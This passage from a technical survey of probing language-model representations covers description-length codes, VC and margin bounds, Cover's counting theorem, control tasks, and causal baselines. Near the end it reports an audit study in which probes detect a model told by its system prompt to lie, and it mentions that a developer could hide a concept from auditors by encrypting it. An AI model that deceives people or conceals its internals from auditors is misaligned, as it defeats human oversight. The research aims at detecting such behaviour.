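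*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines accuracy and effort in one quantity, the length of a message. Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because labels to which it assigns high probability get short codes. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message needs extra bits to make up for that.

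In the online code, they agree in advance on the probe's architecture and training procedure. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and she uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ possible labels and block ends $t_1 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 q_i\big(c_{t_i+1}, \dots, c_{t_{i+1}} \mid r_{t_i+1}, \dots, r_{t_{i+1}}\big),$$

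where $q_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

Suppose we train probes on two layers, using 2,000 texts labelled French or not French. On both layers, the last probe has a loss of 0.05 bits per label, so comparing final losses would show a tie.

| Labels sent | Bits per label, layer 1 | Bits per label, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
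| 401–800 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 801–2,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 290 bits | 550 bits |

Layer 1 has the shorter code because a probe needs fewer examples to learn to detect French from it. Dividing the 2,000 bits of an uncompressed message by each layer's total code length gives compression scores of 6.9 and 3.6.

The variational code sends the probe itself. Its length is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n \log_2 q_\theta(c_i \mid r_i)\Big],$$

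where $\alpha$ is a distribution over the probe's weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term is the cost of describing the probe and the second the cost of the labels. Weights that can vary without harming the predictions are cheap to send.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, an earlier language model, using real part-of-speech tags and a control task that gives each word an arbitrary tag. The code lengths below, in thousands of bits, are for the online code.

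| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, arbitrary tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, arbitrary tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, which holds fixed word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones, but it needed far more bits to do so. With the variational code, the probe for the arbitrary tags was also larger. Both probes started with 1,000 units in each of two hidden layers, and training left 33 and 49 units for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the arbitrary ones.

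Code length also separated trained from untrained networks better than accuracy did. On another part-of-speech dataset, accuracy at layer 1 was 97.8% for trained ELMo and 95.7% for a version with random weights above the word vectors. The online code lengths were 192 thousand bits for the trained network and 294 thousand for the random one.

Across ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units, accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the arbitrary tags in eight, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy but not by code length.

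All ten settings were nonlinear networks, and this stability doesn't extend to every class of probe. For concept B, a logistic probe needs at least 1 bit per label on average, however much data Alice has sent, while a probe that includes the product soon needs almost none. The code length of B therefore depends on the probe class, just as its usable information does. The variational code also requires a choice of the distribution $\alpha$, and *Pareto Probing* warns that one can pick it to favour particular probes.

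Description-length probing remains in use. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the online code to probe for gender, because ordinary probes' results depend heavily on hyperparameters. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses it to probe models of word forms for the sound features of letters, and reports compression scores to compare languages. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses a description-length probe to evaluate explanations of how language models use their context. For neural networks, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) favours the online code over codes that describe the model, because nobody knows how a network's parameter count relates to its effective complexity.

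Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, raise a different objection, that description length depends on the size of the dataset. In the French example, layer 1's description is 260 bits shorter after 2,000 labels. If its probe stayed at 0.05 bits per label while layer 2's improved to 0.02, the gap would shrink by 0.03 bits with each further label, and layer 2 would have the shorter description after about 8,700 more. They propose setting a target loss and measuring how hard it is to learn a probe that reaches it.

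## How much labelled data does a probe need, and which concepts must it miss?

Description length measures how hard a concept was to learn from the labels already collected. With learning theory, we can try to work out beforehand, from the class of probes alone, how many labels would be enough for any concept and input distribution. That number depends on how many different labellings the class can produce.

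### VC dimension

A class of probes shatters a set of representation vectors if, for every way of labelling them 0 or 1, some probe in the class gives exactly those labels. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the class of probes that output 1 when a fixed coordinate is below some cutoff has VC dimension 1. It shatters any single point, but no pair, because no probe in the class can label the lower point 0 and the higher one 1.

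Linear probes on $d$ coordinates have VC dimension $d+1$. For example, they can shatter the $d+1$ points consisting of the zero vector and the $d$ vectors that have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Let $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_d$ be the labels we want for these points, with $+1$ for label 1 and $-1$ for label 0. The probe with bias $b = s_0$ and weights $w_i = s_i - s_0$ gives each point a score equal to its $s_i$.

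Linear probes in $d$ dimensions can't shatter $d+2$ points. By Radon's theorem, any such set of points splits into two groups whose convex hulls overlap (a group's convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains it). A linear score that is positive on one group is positive on its whole hull, and the same holds for negative scores. If a probe scored one group positive and the other negative, its score at a point in both hulls would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. In the four-point example, the two hulls are the diagonals of the square, which cross at $(0,0)$, and the impossible labelling is concept B.

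The VC dimension here equals the number of trainable parameters, but in general having few parameters doesn't guarantee a small VC dimension. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives a class with a single parameter, $\lceil 0.5 \sin(\theta x) \rceil$, whose VC dimension is infinite. For any labelling of suitably chosen points, a large enough $\theta$ can make the wave oscillate fast enough to match the labels.

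### How many labels are enough

Suppose that some probe in the class is perfect, and that training returns a probe with no mistakes on $m$ examples drawn independently from the input distribution. A fixed probe with a true error above $\varepsilon$ makes no mistakes on those examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If the class has $|\mathcal{Q}|$ members, the probability that any bad probe looks perfect is at most $|\mathcal{Q}|\,e^{-\varepsilon m}$, and

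$$m \ge \frac{\ln |\mathcal{Q}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

labels keep it below $\delta$.

There are infinitely many linear probes, but they produce only finitely many labellings of a finite sample. Sauer's lemma limits the number. A class with VC dimension $D$ produces at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{D} \binom{m}{i} \le \left(\frac{em}{D}\right)^{D}$$

labellings of $m$ points (the second inequality needs $m > D+1$), which for large $m$ is far below the $2^m$ labellings that exist. Working with this count instead of $|\mathcal{Q}|$ takes more care, and leads to the standard bounds. If some probe in the class is perfect, the number of labels needed to get the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ satisfies

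$$C_1\,\frac{D + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \;\le\; m \;\le\; C_2\,\frac{D\ln(1/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

If no probe is perfect, the aim is to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, and

$$C_1\,\frac{D + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} \;\le\; m \;\le\; C_2\,\frac{D + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The second case needs more labelled data because one mistake no longer rules a probe out. There must be enough data to distinguish, for example, a probe with a 20% error rate from one with a 25% error rate.

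A layer with $d = 4{,}096$ coordinates gives $D = 4{,}097$. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David leave the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ unspecified, so we set them to 1 and read the results as orders of magnitude. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bounds give between 82,000 and 246,000 labels if a perfect linear probe exists, and 1.6 million if none does. The constants are known for a cutoff on one chosen coordinate, where $\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon \approx 106$ labels are enough if some cutoff is perfect.

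An example illustrates the lower bounds. Suppose linear probes shatter a set of 4,097 texts, and each text is labelled by a coin flip. Some linear probe labels all the texts correctly, however the flips land. Now suppose 1,600 training examples are drawn at random from these texts, with repeats allowed. About 68% of the texts are never drawn, and their labels are independent of the training data, so any training method gets half of them wrong on average. This gives an error rate of about 34%, even though the class contains a perfect probe. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version that covers training sets of up to 2,048 examples at this width. For every training method, there is a distribution and a concept that some linear probe labels perfectly, on which the method has at least a 1/7 chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more.

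The French probe's 95% on held-out texts, after training on 1,600, is consistent with the bounds because they have to cover the worst concept, and French may be an easy one. We can also trust the 95% without the bounds. The 400 held-out texts test a single probe, fixed before being tested on them, so the size of the class doesn't matter. By Hoeffding's inequality, the score on $n$ held-out examples is off by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$, so with 95% confidence the true accuracy is at least 88%. The very large label counts in the bounds matter mostly for negative results. If the probe had scored 60%, we could not conclude that the layer lacks a good linear probe for French, because 1,600 labels might not have been enough to find it.

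### Why perfect training accuracy proves nothing

A probe's score on its own training examples depends partly on how many labels it can fit. Cover (1965) worked out this number for linear classifiers in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*. He found that a family of surfaces with $k$ degrees of freedom has a "natural separating capacity" of $2k$ points.

We can count the possible labellings by treating each linear probe as a point in a space of $k = d+1$ dimensions, one for each weight and one for the constant. Each text defines a flat boundary through the origin of this space, which separates the probes that label the text 1 from those that label it 0. The boundaries for $N$ texts divide the space into regions. Each region contains the probes that produce one particular labelling, so the number of possible labellings, $C(N,k)$, is the number of regions.

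Now add one more text. The old boundaries divide the new boundary, which has $k-1$ dimensions, into $C(N,k-1)$ pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Therefore

$$C(N+1,k) = C(N,k) + C(N,k-1), \qquad C(N,k) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{N-1}{i}.$$

This holds for points in general position, meaning that no $d+1$ of them lie on a common hyperplane (in the plane, no three on a line). Cover and Efron credit the underlying geometric theorem to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Schläfli, who extended it to any number of dimensions.

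Dividing by $2^N$ gives the fraction of labellings that a linear probe can fit, which the blog post *Linear separability* (2015) writes as

$$F(N,d) = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{i} \quad \text{for } N \ge d+1,$$

and as 1 for fewer points. It is also the probability of getting at most $d$ heads in $N-1$ coin tosses. In the four-point example it is $(1+3+3)/8$, so linear probes can produce 14 of the 16 labellings. The missing two are B and its opposite.

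For a layer with 4,096 coordinates, the fraction stays near 1 over a wide range of labelled-example counts, then drops sharply as the count grows further. The middle values below come from a normal approximation like the one in the notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

| Labelled texts | Share of labellings that some linear probe fits perfectly |
|---|---|
| 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98.5% |
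| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | less than $10^{-70}$ |

With up to 4,097 texts, then, a perfect fit to the training labels is possible whatever the labels are. The investigator could have labelled her 1,600 texts by whether they have an even number of letters, or by tossing a coin, and still found a linear probe with 100% training accuracy. (Some probing studies train on arbitrary labels deliberately, as a control.)

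The cutting argument also shows how often the training labels fail to determine a new text's label, even when a probe fits them perfectly. If the new text's boundary splits the region of probes that fit all the training labels, some of those probes label the text 1 and others label it 0. This happens for a fraction $C(N,k-1)/C(N,k)$ of the labellings that a probe can fit. With 1,600 texts the fraction is 1, so the training labels never determine the new one. It is still about a third with 16,388 texts, and about a ninth with 40,970.

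Training sets below capacity are common in current work. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses 2,000 training examples in its main comparisons for one task, predicting 128 tokens into a solution whether a model will get a maths problem right. A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates could fit any labels on that many examples. The paper also tries a probe that reads each activation relative to 300 reference examples, called anchors. If that means one coordinate per anchor, the capacity drops to 602, and the probe would almost certainly fail to fit coin-flip labels on 2,000 examples.

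Adding products of coordinates instead lets a probe fit more labellings. On the four points, a linear probe that can also use $uv$ has four free parameters and can produce all 16 labellings, so the change that lets it read B also lets it fit every other labelling. On 4,096 coordinates, allowing all squares and pairwise products raises the number of weights to about 8.4 million.

### Margins and regularisation

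Most practical probes generalise from far fewer labels than the VC bounds require, possibly because the classes they separate lie far apart. A linear probe has margin $\gamma$ if its weight vector has length 1 and every example lies on the correct side of the boundary at a distance of at least $\gamma$. Let $R$ be the length of the longest representation vector, including an extra coordinate that always equals 1 to account for the constant term.

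The perceptron, one of the oldest learning algorithms, shows why the margin matters. It starts with $w = 0$ and goes through the examples one at a time. When it gets one wrong it adds the representation to $w$ if the label is 1, and subtracts it if the label is 0. Suppose that some weight vector $w^*$ of length 1 has margin $\gamma$. Each correction raises $w \cdot w^*$ by at least $\gamma$ and raises $\|w\|^2$ by at most $R^2$. After $K$ corrections,

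$$K\gamma \;\le\; w \cdot w^* \;\le\; \|w\| \;\le\; \sqrt{K}\,R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad K \le \left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

The mistake bound, $(R/\gamma)^2$, does not depend on the number of coordinates. In a single pass over $m$ random examples, the chance of a mistake on each new example is the current probe's error rate, so the expected average error of the probes used during the pass is at most $(R/\gamma)^2/m$. If the longest vector is ten times the margin, 1,600 labels guarantee an expected average error of at most 6.25%, whether the layer has 40 coordinates or 4,096.

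This benefit doesn't extend to arbitrary labels. If $N$ representation vectors of length $R$ are all at right angles to each other and are labelled by coin flips, a linear probe can fit the labels, but its margin is at most $R/\sqrt{N}$. The bound then allows $N$ mistakes on $N$ examples, so it guarantees nothing. A wide margin on many examples is therefore more informative than a perfect fit alone.

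Real data usually include a few examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. The soft-margin support vector machine, covered in the lecture notes *Crash course on learning theory, part 1* (2015), allows such violations but penalises them, along with large weights. If a probe has to score at least 1 in the right direction on every example, its margin is at least $1/\|w\|$, so a shorter weight vector guarantees a wider margin. Penalising large weights therefore favours wide margins, and it has the same effect in logistic probes. For probes with $\|w\| \le B$ and a loss such as log loss, a sufficient number of labels grows with $(BR/\varepsilon)^2$ rather than $d/\varepsilon^2$.

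An investigator can calculate the VC dimension from the width of the layer, but the margin depends on the layer, the concept and the inputs together, and can only be found by training probes.

### Most labellings lie outside any fixed class

More data can help training find the best probe in a class, but it can't add probes to the class. Sauer's lemma limits how many labellings a class of bounded VC dimension can produce. A million texts have $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible binary labellings. Linear probes on 4,096 coordinates have VC dimension 4,097, so they produce at most $(e \cdot 10^6/4{,}097)^{4{,}097}$ of them, or about $2^{38{,}400}$. The chance that some linear probe reproduces a labelling picked uniformly at random is therefore at most about $2^{-961{,}600}$.

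Allowing mistakes hardly changes this. For each labelling that a probe produces, at most $2^{0.8813 \times 1{,}000{,}000}$ others differ from it on 30% of the texts or fewer. Multiplying this by the number of labellings that linear probes can produce gives about $2^{919{,}700}$, a minute share of all possible labellings. For nearly every labelling, then, no linear probe gets even 70% of the texts right. A class with a larger fixed $D$ has the same limitation on a larger set of texts.

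I would not give this argument much weight on its own, because almost none of those labellings is a concept that anyone could state.

A one-page definition has about 2,000 characters. If each is drawn from a set of 100, there are at most $100^{2000}$ such definitions, or about $2^{13{,}300}$. That is far fewer than $2^{38{,}400}$, so we can't use counting to rule out that linear probes cover every concept with a one-page definition.

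To show that they don't, we need a particular concept, and B will do. Extend it to $n$ coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the label be 1 when the number of negative coordinates is even. The best accuracy of any linear probe is

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{2^n}\binom{n-1}{\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor},$$

which is 75% for two coordinates, 62% for ten and 54% for a hundred. The definition takes one line, the layer settles the label completely, and no quantity of labelled data will get a linear probe past 54%.

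Unlike a random labelling, a real task can have patterns that a probe can learn without a trained model. *Reasoning as State Transition* claims that a small probe can't solve a complex task by itself, and reports as evidence that its nearly linear probe does about as well as majority guessing on a model with random weights. This is true of most of its tasks. But on the easiest multiple-choice version of one deduction task, the probe scored 57.24% with random weights, while always giving the most common answer scores 25%, so that task evidently has such patterns.

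### A good probe that nobody can find

A concept can also be impossible to learn in practice because finding a probe for it would take too much computation, even if the class contains a perfect probe and there are plenty of labels. Kearns and Valiant proved results of this kind in 1989, using cryptographic assumptions.

In RSA encryption, for example, anyone can encrypt a number with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can easily decrypt it. Suppose the inputs are encrypted numbers and the concept is "the original number is odd". A class of moderate-sized circuits contains one that computes the label perfectly, because it has the private key built in, and the class's VC dimension is small enough that a manageable number of labels would identify a good circuit. Anyone can also generate labelled examples by picking numbers, noting whether each is odd, and encrypting them.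 If a fast algorithm could learn from these examples to predict the label even slightly better than chance, anyone could use it to break RSA.

Kearns and Valiant's results apply to Boolean formulas, finite automata and shallow networks of threshold units, whatever kind of function the learner returns. They depend on the unproven assumption that problems such as factoring large numbers are hard.

Linear probes mostly avoid this difficulty. If a linear probe can fit the training labels perfectly, linear programming finds one quickly. If none can, finding the one with the fewest mistakes is computationally hard in general, so investigators minimise log loss instead. This is easy, but the resulting probe may not be the one with the fewest mistakes, as with concept B.

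### Rege's results

All of this is textbook theory or follows from it. In his abstract, Rege claims that his framework yields theorems specifically about probing generative models. They cover sample complexity, the limits of probing in high-dimensional spaces, and "significant limitations in probing strategies in the worst case". The abstract gives no rates or constants and doesn't specify whether the worst-case limits come from counting, lack of data or computational hardness. The VC bounds apply to any framework that, like his, has yes-or-no concepts and a class of shallow classifiers, as long as that class has finite VC dimension, but they should not be mistaken for his theorems.

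He infers that "comprehensive auditing" might be hard even with full access to a model's internals, but that depends on what "comprehensive" means. If an audit has to detect every property that a layer might carry, the counting argument rules it out. An auditor with a list of concepts is much better off. To test 1,000 concepts on the same texts and have all 1,000 guarantees hold at once, she replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/1{,}000$, which adds 6.9 to a numerator that already contains 4,097. She needs hardly any more texts, although each text now needs 1,000 labels.

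Worst cases matter more when someone has a reason to create one. A developer who wanted to hide a concept from auditors could, in principle, have a model store it in encrypted form. Ordinary training isn't designed to hide concepts, so for ordinary models the question is how far the worst case is from what researchers find in experiments.

### How many labels real probes needed

In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to turn a learning-theory bound into practical advice for comparing two probing set-ups, such as two language models on one task. The investigator first runs a small pilot study, takes half the difference between the two accuracies as the error she can tolerate, and solves the bound for the number of training examples needed.

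Their bound is for finite classes. They treat each weight as a 32-bit number, so a linear probe has finitely many possible settings, and with probability $1-\delta$ the trained probe's accuracy is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal{Q}|/\delta)}{m}}$$

of the best. For 4,096 coordinates, 65,536 examples and $\delta = 10^{-8}$ they get 0.039, which looks very usable. But they take the size of the class to be $2^{32} \times 4{,}097$. Each of the 4,097 weights can take $2^{32}$ values independently of the others, so the size is $(2^{32})^{4{,}097}$. With that correction the bound is about 1.67, which says nothing, since two accuracies can't differ by more than 1. To bring it down to 0.05 would take about 73 million examples, where Zhu and colleagues give 40,000.

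Their experiments are still useful because they measured how much data the comparisons needed in practice. They used McNemar's test, which compares two probes using only the test examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong, and counted a dataset as large enough if the test detected the difference at least 80% of the time.

| Comparison | Training examples recommended | Training examples that were enough |
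|---|---|---|
| BERT against BERT damaged by training on scrambled text, detecting swapped words | 17,331 to 49,647 | 1,024 |
| BERT against GloVe word vectors, detecting tense | 158,315 to 4,600,037 | 16,384 |
| Linear against small nonlinear probe, sentence length | 40,001 to 148,437 | 12,288 |
| Linear against small nonlinear probe, detecting swapped words | 801,472 to 7,757,460 | more than about 65,600, if any number |

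Zhu and colleagues attribute the variation within a row to probes that training did not fully optimize. The recommendations magnify such errors because they depend on the inverse square of the pilot difference. The last row may have no difference to detect, and Zhu and colleagues consider its recommendations meaningless.

Even with the undersized class, the recommendations were at least three times what the experiments needed. With the class counted correctly, the recommendation from the smallest pilot in the first row would be about 7.9 million examples, where 1,024 were enough. The comparison is a little unfair to the bound, which guarantees that each trained probe is close to the best in its class for any distribution, while McNemar's test only checks whether two particular trained probes differ. But the gap is too large for the bound to be useful for planning.

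In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) directly varied how much of the model an auditor sees, how many queries she makes, and how large her probe is, rather than relying on bounds. The auditor first sees only the model's output, then also its output probabilities or raw score, and then its hidden layers, added from the last to the first. For two of their three audit tasks, they trained well over a thousand small classifiers to audit, and for the third they used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

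The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The label describes a whole model, not an input. More queries and larger probes helped much more than using hidden layers did, as one would expect, because the gap is defined by the outputs.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the classifier's response to a different input, and the probe had to detect this. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes given only the yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5 regardless of their size or the number of queries. More data can't help when the auditor sees the same thing whether or not the response was manipulated. Adding the classifier's raw score raised the average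 AUROC by 0.08. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, then the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. With this added information, more queries helped, up to about 100 per classifier.

The third task was to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie, after training on cases where the system prompt told the model either to be truthful or to deceive.

| Transcripts | Without hidden layers | With the last hidden layer |
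|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |

An AUROC of 0.92 from 100 transcripts is remarkable next to the VC bounds. Goyal and colleagues compressed each layer to 256 coordinates, and even a linear probe on that many could fit any labels on 100 examples in general position. The concept must have been an easy one for these layers. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. (The transcripts are not independent draws, as the bounds would require. There were about 450 statements per model, with 6 to 12 transcripts each, so 3,000 training transcripts cover only some 315 statements.)

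With the most data and full access, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds. In one of these other kinds, a model under pressure to prevent harm chose a different answer from its usual one, and the probes for Llama and Mistral scored only 0.49 and 0.47. More training data often made performance on the other kinds worse. It held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined, while accuracy on the original kind kept rising. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes learned details peculiar to the original kind from the extra examples, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive. The VC bounds don't apply here, because they assume that the probe will face the same distribution it was trained on.

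## When does a successful probe show that the model represents the concept?

A probe that scores 95% on held-out French texts may still not show that the model represents the concept, for two reasons. The probe, rather than the model, may have learned to recognise French, using activations that encode little more than the identity of the words. Or the activations may encode the concept without the rest of the model ever using it. Researchers test the first possibility mainly by changing the labels, and the second by changing the activations.

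### Control tasks

To test how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on labels that a language model would not be expected to represent. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in proportion to how common the real tags are, and kept it the same in every sentence. "Love" might always be tagged as a number, for example. No rule of English predicts these tags, so a probe has to identify the word from its vector and memorize the word's tag. It can only guess the tags of words that are not in its training data.

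A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 training sentences.

| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
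| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the arbitrary ones, so the extra capacity helped almost entirely with memorising. Cutting that layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes. Moderate dropout reduced the larger network's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1.

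The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the nonlinear probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them. If so, the probe computed part of the tag itself, much as a probe that multiplies two coordinates computes part of concept B.

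A less selective probe can be more informative. In a harder task, probes had to find the word that each word depends on in the sentence's grammatical tree. The control task gave each distinct word a fixed target, which was either the word itself, the first word in the sentence or the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative. Hewitt and Liang think its higher accuracy on the real task may still reflect syntactic information that a bilinear probe can't read, so they accept that an investigator might prefer the nonlinear probe.

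A control task must attach its random labels to a feature that appears in both training and test texts, such as the newspaper each text comes from. If an investigator instead gave each of her French and English texts its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new texts, so every probe would look selective.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes this approach. Its probes use hidden states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching a state (inserting it into another run of the model) will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so the control probe can learn only how often each position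 succeeds. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, so position alone can't explain their success. The average margin was 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### What selectivity measures

Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe can learn a control task. But the probe needs to identify the word, and some layers make that easier than others. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy in their layer comparison gives the following control scores for a linear probe.

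| Representation | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe has the same design in each row, so the differences on the arbitrary tags come from the representations. Hewitt and Liang use these differences to reinterpret the earlier finding that the first layer gives slightly better accuracy on parts of speech. This may be because word identity is easier to read there and helps with tagging. The second layer comes close with less help from word identity, which suggests that it carries more information about parts of speech themselves. This reading is reasonable, but it treats selectivity as a property of the layer and the probe together.

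*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports the same problem with a probe that gets its labels by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on arbitrary tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared. The paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation can't encode random labels. If the control score came from the probe alone, the probe should be able to learn the control task from any representation.

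Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs controls but object to control tasks. A control task gives each word the same tag everywhere, whereas in real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best model for a control task memorises a tag for each word and guesses the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words, so the task is not much like natural language. Their argument about unrestricted probes also applies, since a vector that determines its word also determines the word's arbitrary tag. Low selectivity is a good warning that a probe could have succeeded by memorising words, but it can't establish that the probe did so on the real labels.

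### A control that changes the world behind the text

Jin and Rinard treat concepts as hidden causes of the training text, and they replace arbitrary labels with labels from an alternative world. In their grid world, a set of rules $M$ determines how each action moves the robot. These rules affect a probe's accuracy along three causal paths: through the language model's training text, through the probe's training labels, and through the labels used to score the probe. Only the first path bears on whether the language model learned the concept.

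Let $\mathrm{acc}(M_0, M_1)$ be the expected accuracy when the language model trains on text from rules $M_0$ and the probe trains and is scored on labels from rules $M_1$. To isolate the path through the model, one changes the model's training text and keeps the labels:

$$\mathrm{NIE}_{M,M'} = \mathrm{acc}(M,M) - \mathrm{acc}(M',M).$$

This is the necessary indirect effect, the accuracy that would disappear if the model had grown up in the world $M'$. Measuring it directly means training a second language model from scratch, which is prohibitively expensive for a large one. It is much cheaper to keep the model and train a second probe on labels from $M'$, which gives the gap

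$$\Delta = \mathrm{acc}(M,M) - \mathrm{acc}(M,M').$$

A positive gap could simply mean that the labels from $M'$ are harder to predict. Jin and Rinard therefore call $M'$ a valid baseline only if

$$\mathrm{acc}(M',M') \ge \mathrm{acc}(M,M) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{acc}(M,M') \ge \mathrm{acc}(M',M).$$

The alternative world must be at least as easy as the real one, both when the model and the labels come from the same world and when they come from different ones. The rest of the proof takes two lines. By the inequality for different worlds,

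$$\mathrm{NIE}_{M,M'} = \mathrm{acc}(M,M) - \mathrm{acc}(M',M) \ge \Delta,$$

and by the inequality for matching worlds,

$$\mathrm{NIE}_{M',M} = \mathrm{acc}(M',M') - \mathrm{acc}(M,M') \ge \Delta.$$

So if the gap is positive, the effect through the model is positive too, whichever world one takes as the starting point.

The accuracies below are invented to show how this works.

| Language model trained on | Labels from $M$ | Labels from $M'$ |
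|---|---|---|
| Text from $M$ | 80% | 65% |
| Text from $M'$ | 60% | 82% |

The investigator has only the model in the top row, where the gap is 15 points. Both conditions hold, because 82 is at least 80 and 65 is at least 60. The two effects are $80 - 60 = 20$ points and $82 - 65 = 17$ points, both at least as large as the gap. (Jin and Rinard's own proof also states that the first effect can't exceed the second. These numbers show that this doesn't follow from the conditions, but the result doesn't need it.)

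Suppose instead that probes score 70% on labels from $M$ and 55% on labels from $M'$, whichever text the model trained on. The gap is again 15 points, but the effect through the model is zero. Both conditions fail because 55 is less than 70, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The conditions involve the bottom row of the table, which the investigator wants to avoid measuring, so she needs some other reason to believe them. In the grid world the reason is symmetry. Jin and Rinard's alternative rules permute the meanings of three actions, so that "turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward and "move" turns it right. A model that only ever saw the altered world would find it no harder to learn, since only the names of the actions have changed. With the help of a mirror image of the grid, the same argument makes the two sides of the other condition equal. (The text lists the grid's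 cells in a fixed order, so the mirror symmetry isn't quite exact.)

### The grid-world results

Jin and Rinard probed their 350-million-parameter model for the robot's position, its direction and whether a rock was in front of it, after each action of a program. They used linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers, each with 500,000 samples. In the probing texts, they replaced the final grid with a second copy of the starting grid, because the real final grid would have revealed which rules were in force.

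By the end of training, the gap was significantly positive for all three kinds of probe. This was true whether the probes were trained and scored on bound grids (which the training data determine), trained and scored on free grids (which the data leave open), or trained on one kind and scored on the other. The approximate results for probes trained and scored on the same kind of grid were as follows.

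| Grids | Probe | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | one hidden layer | 48% | 12 points |
| Bound | two hidden layers | 51% | 15 points |
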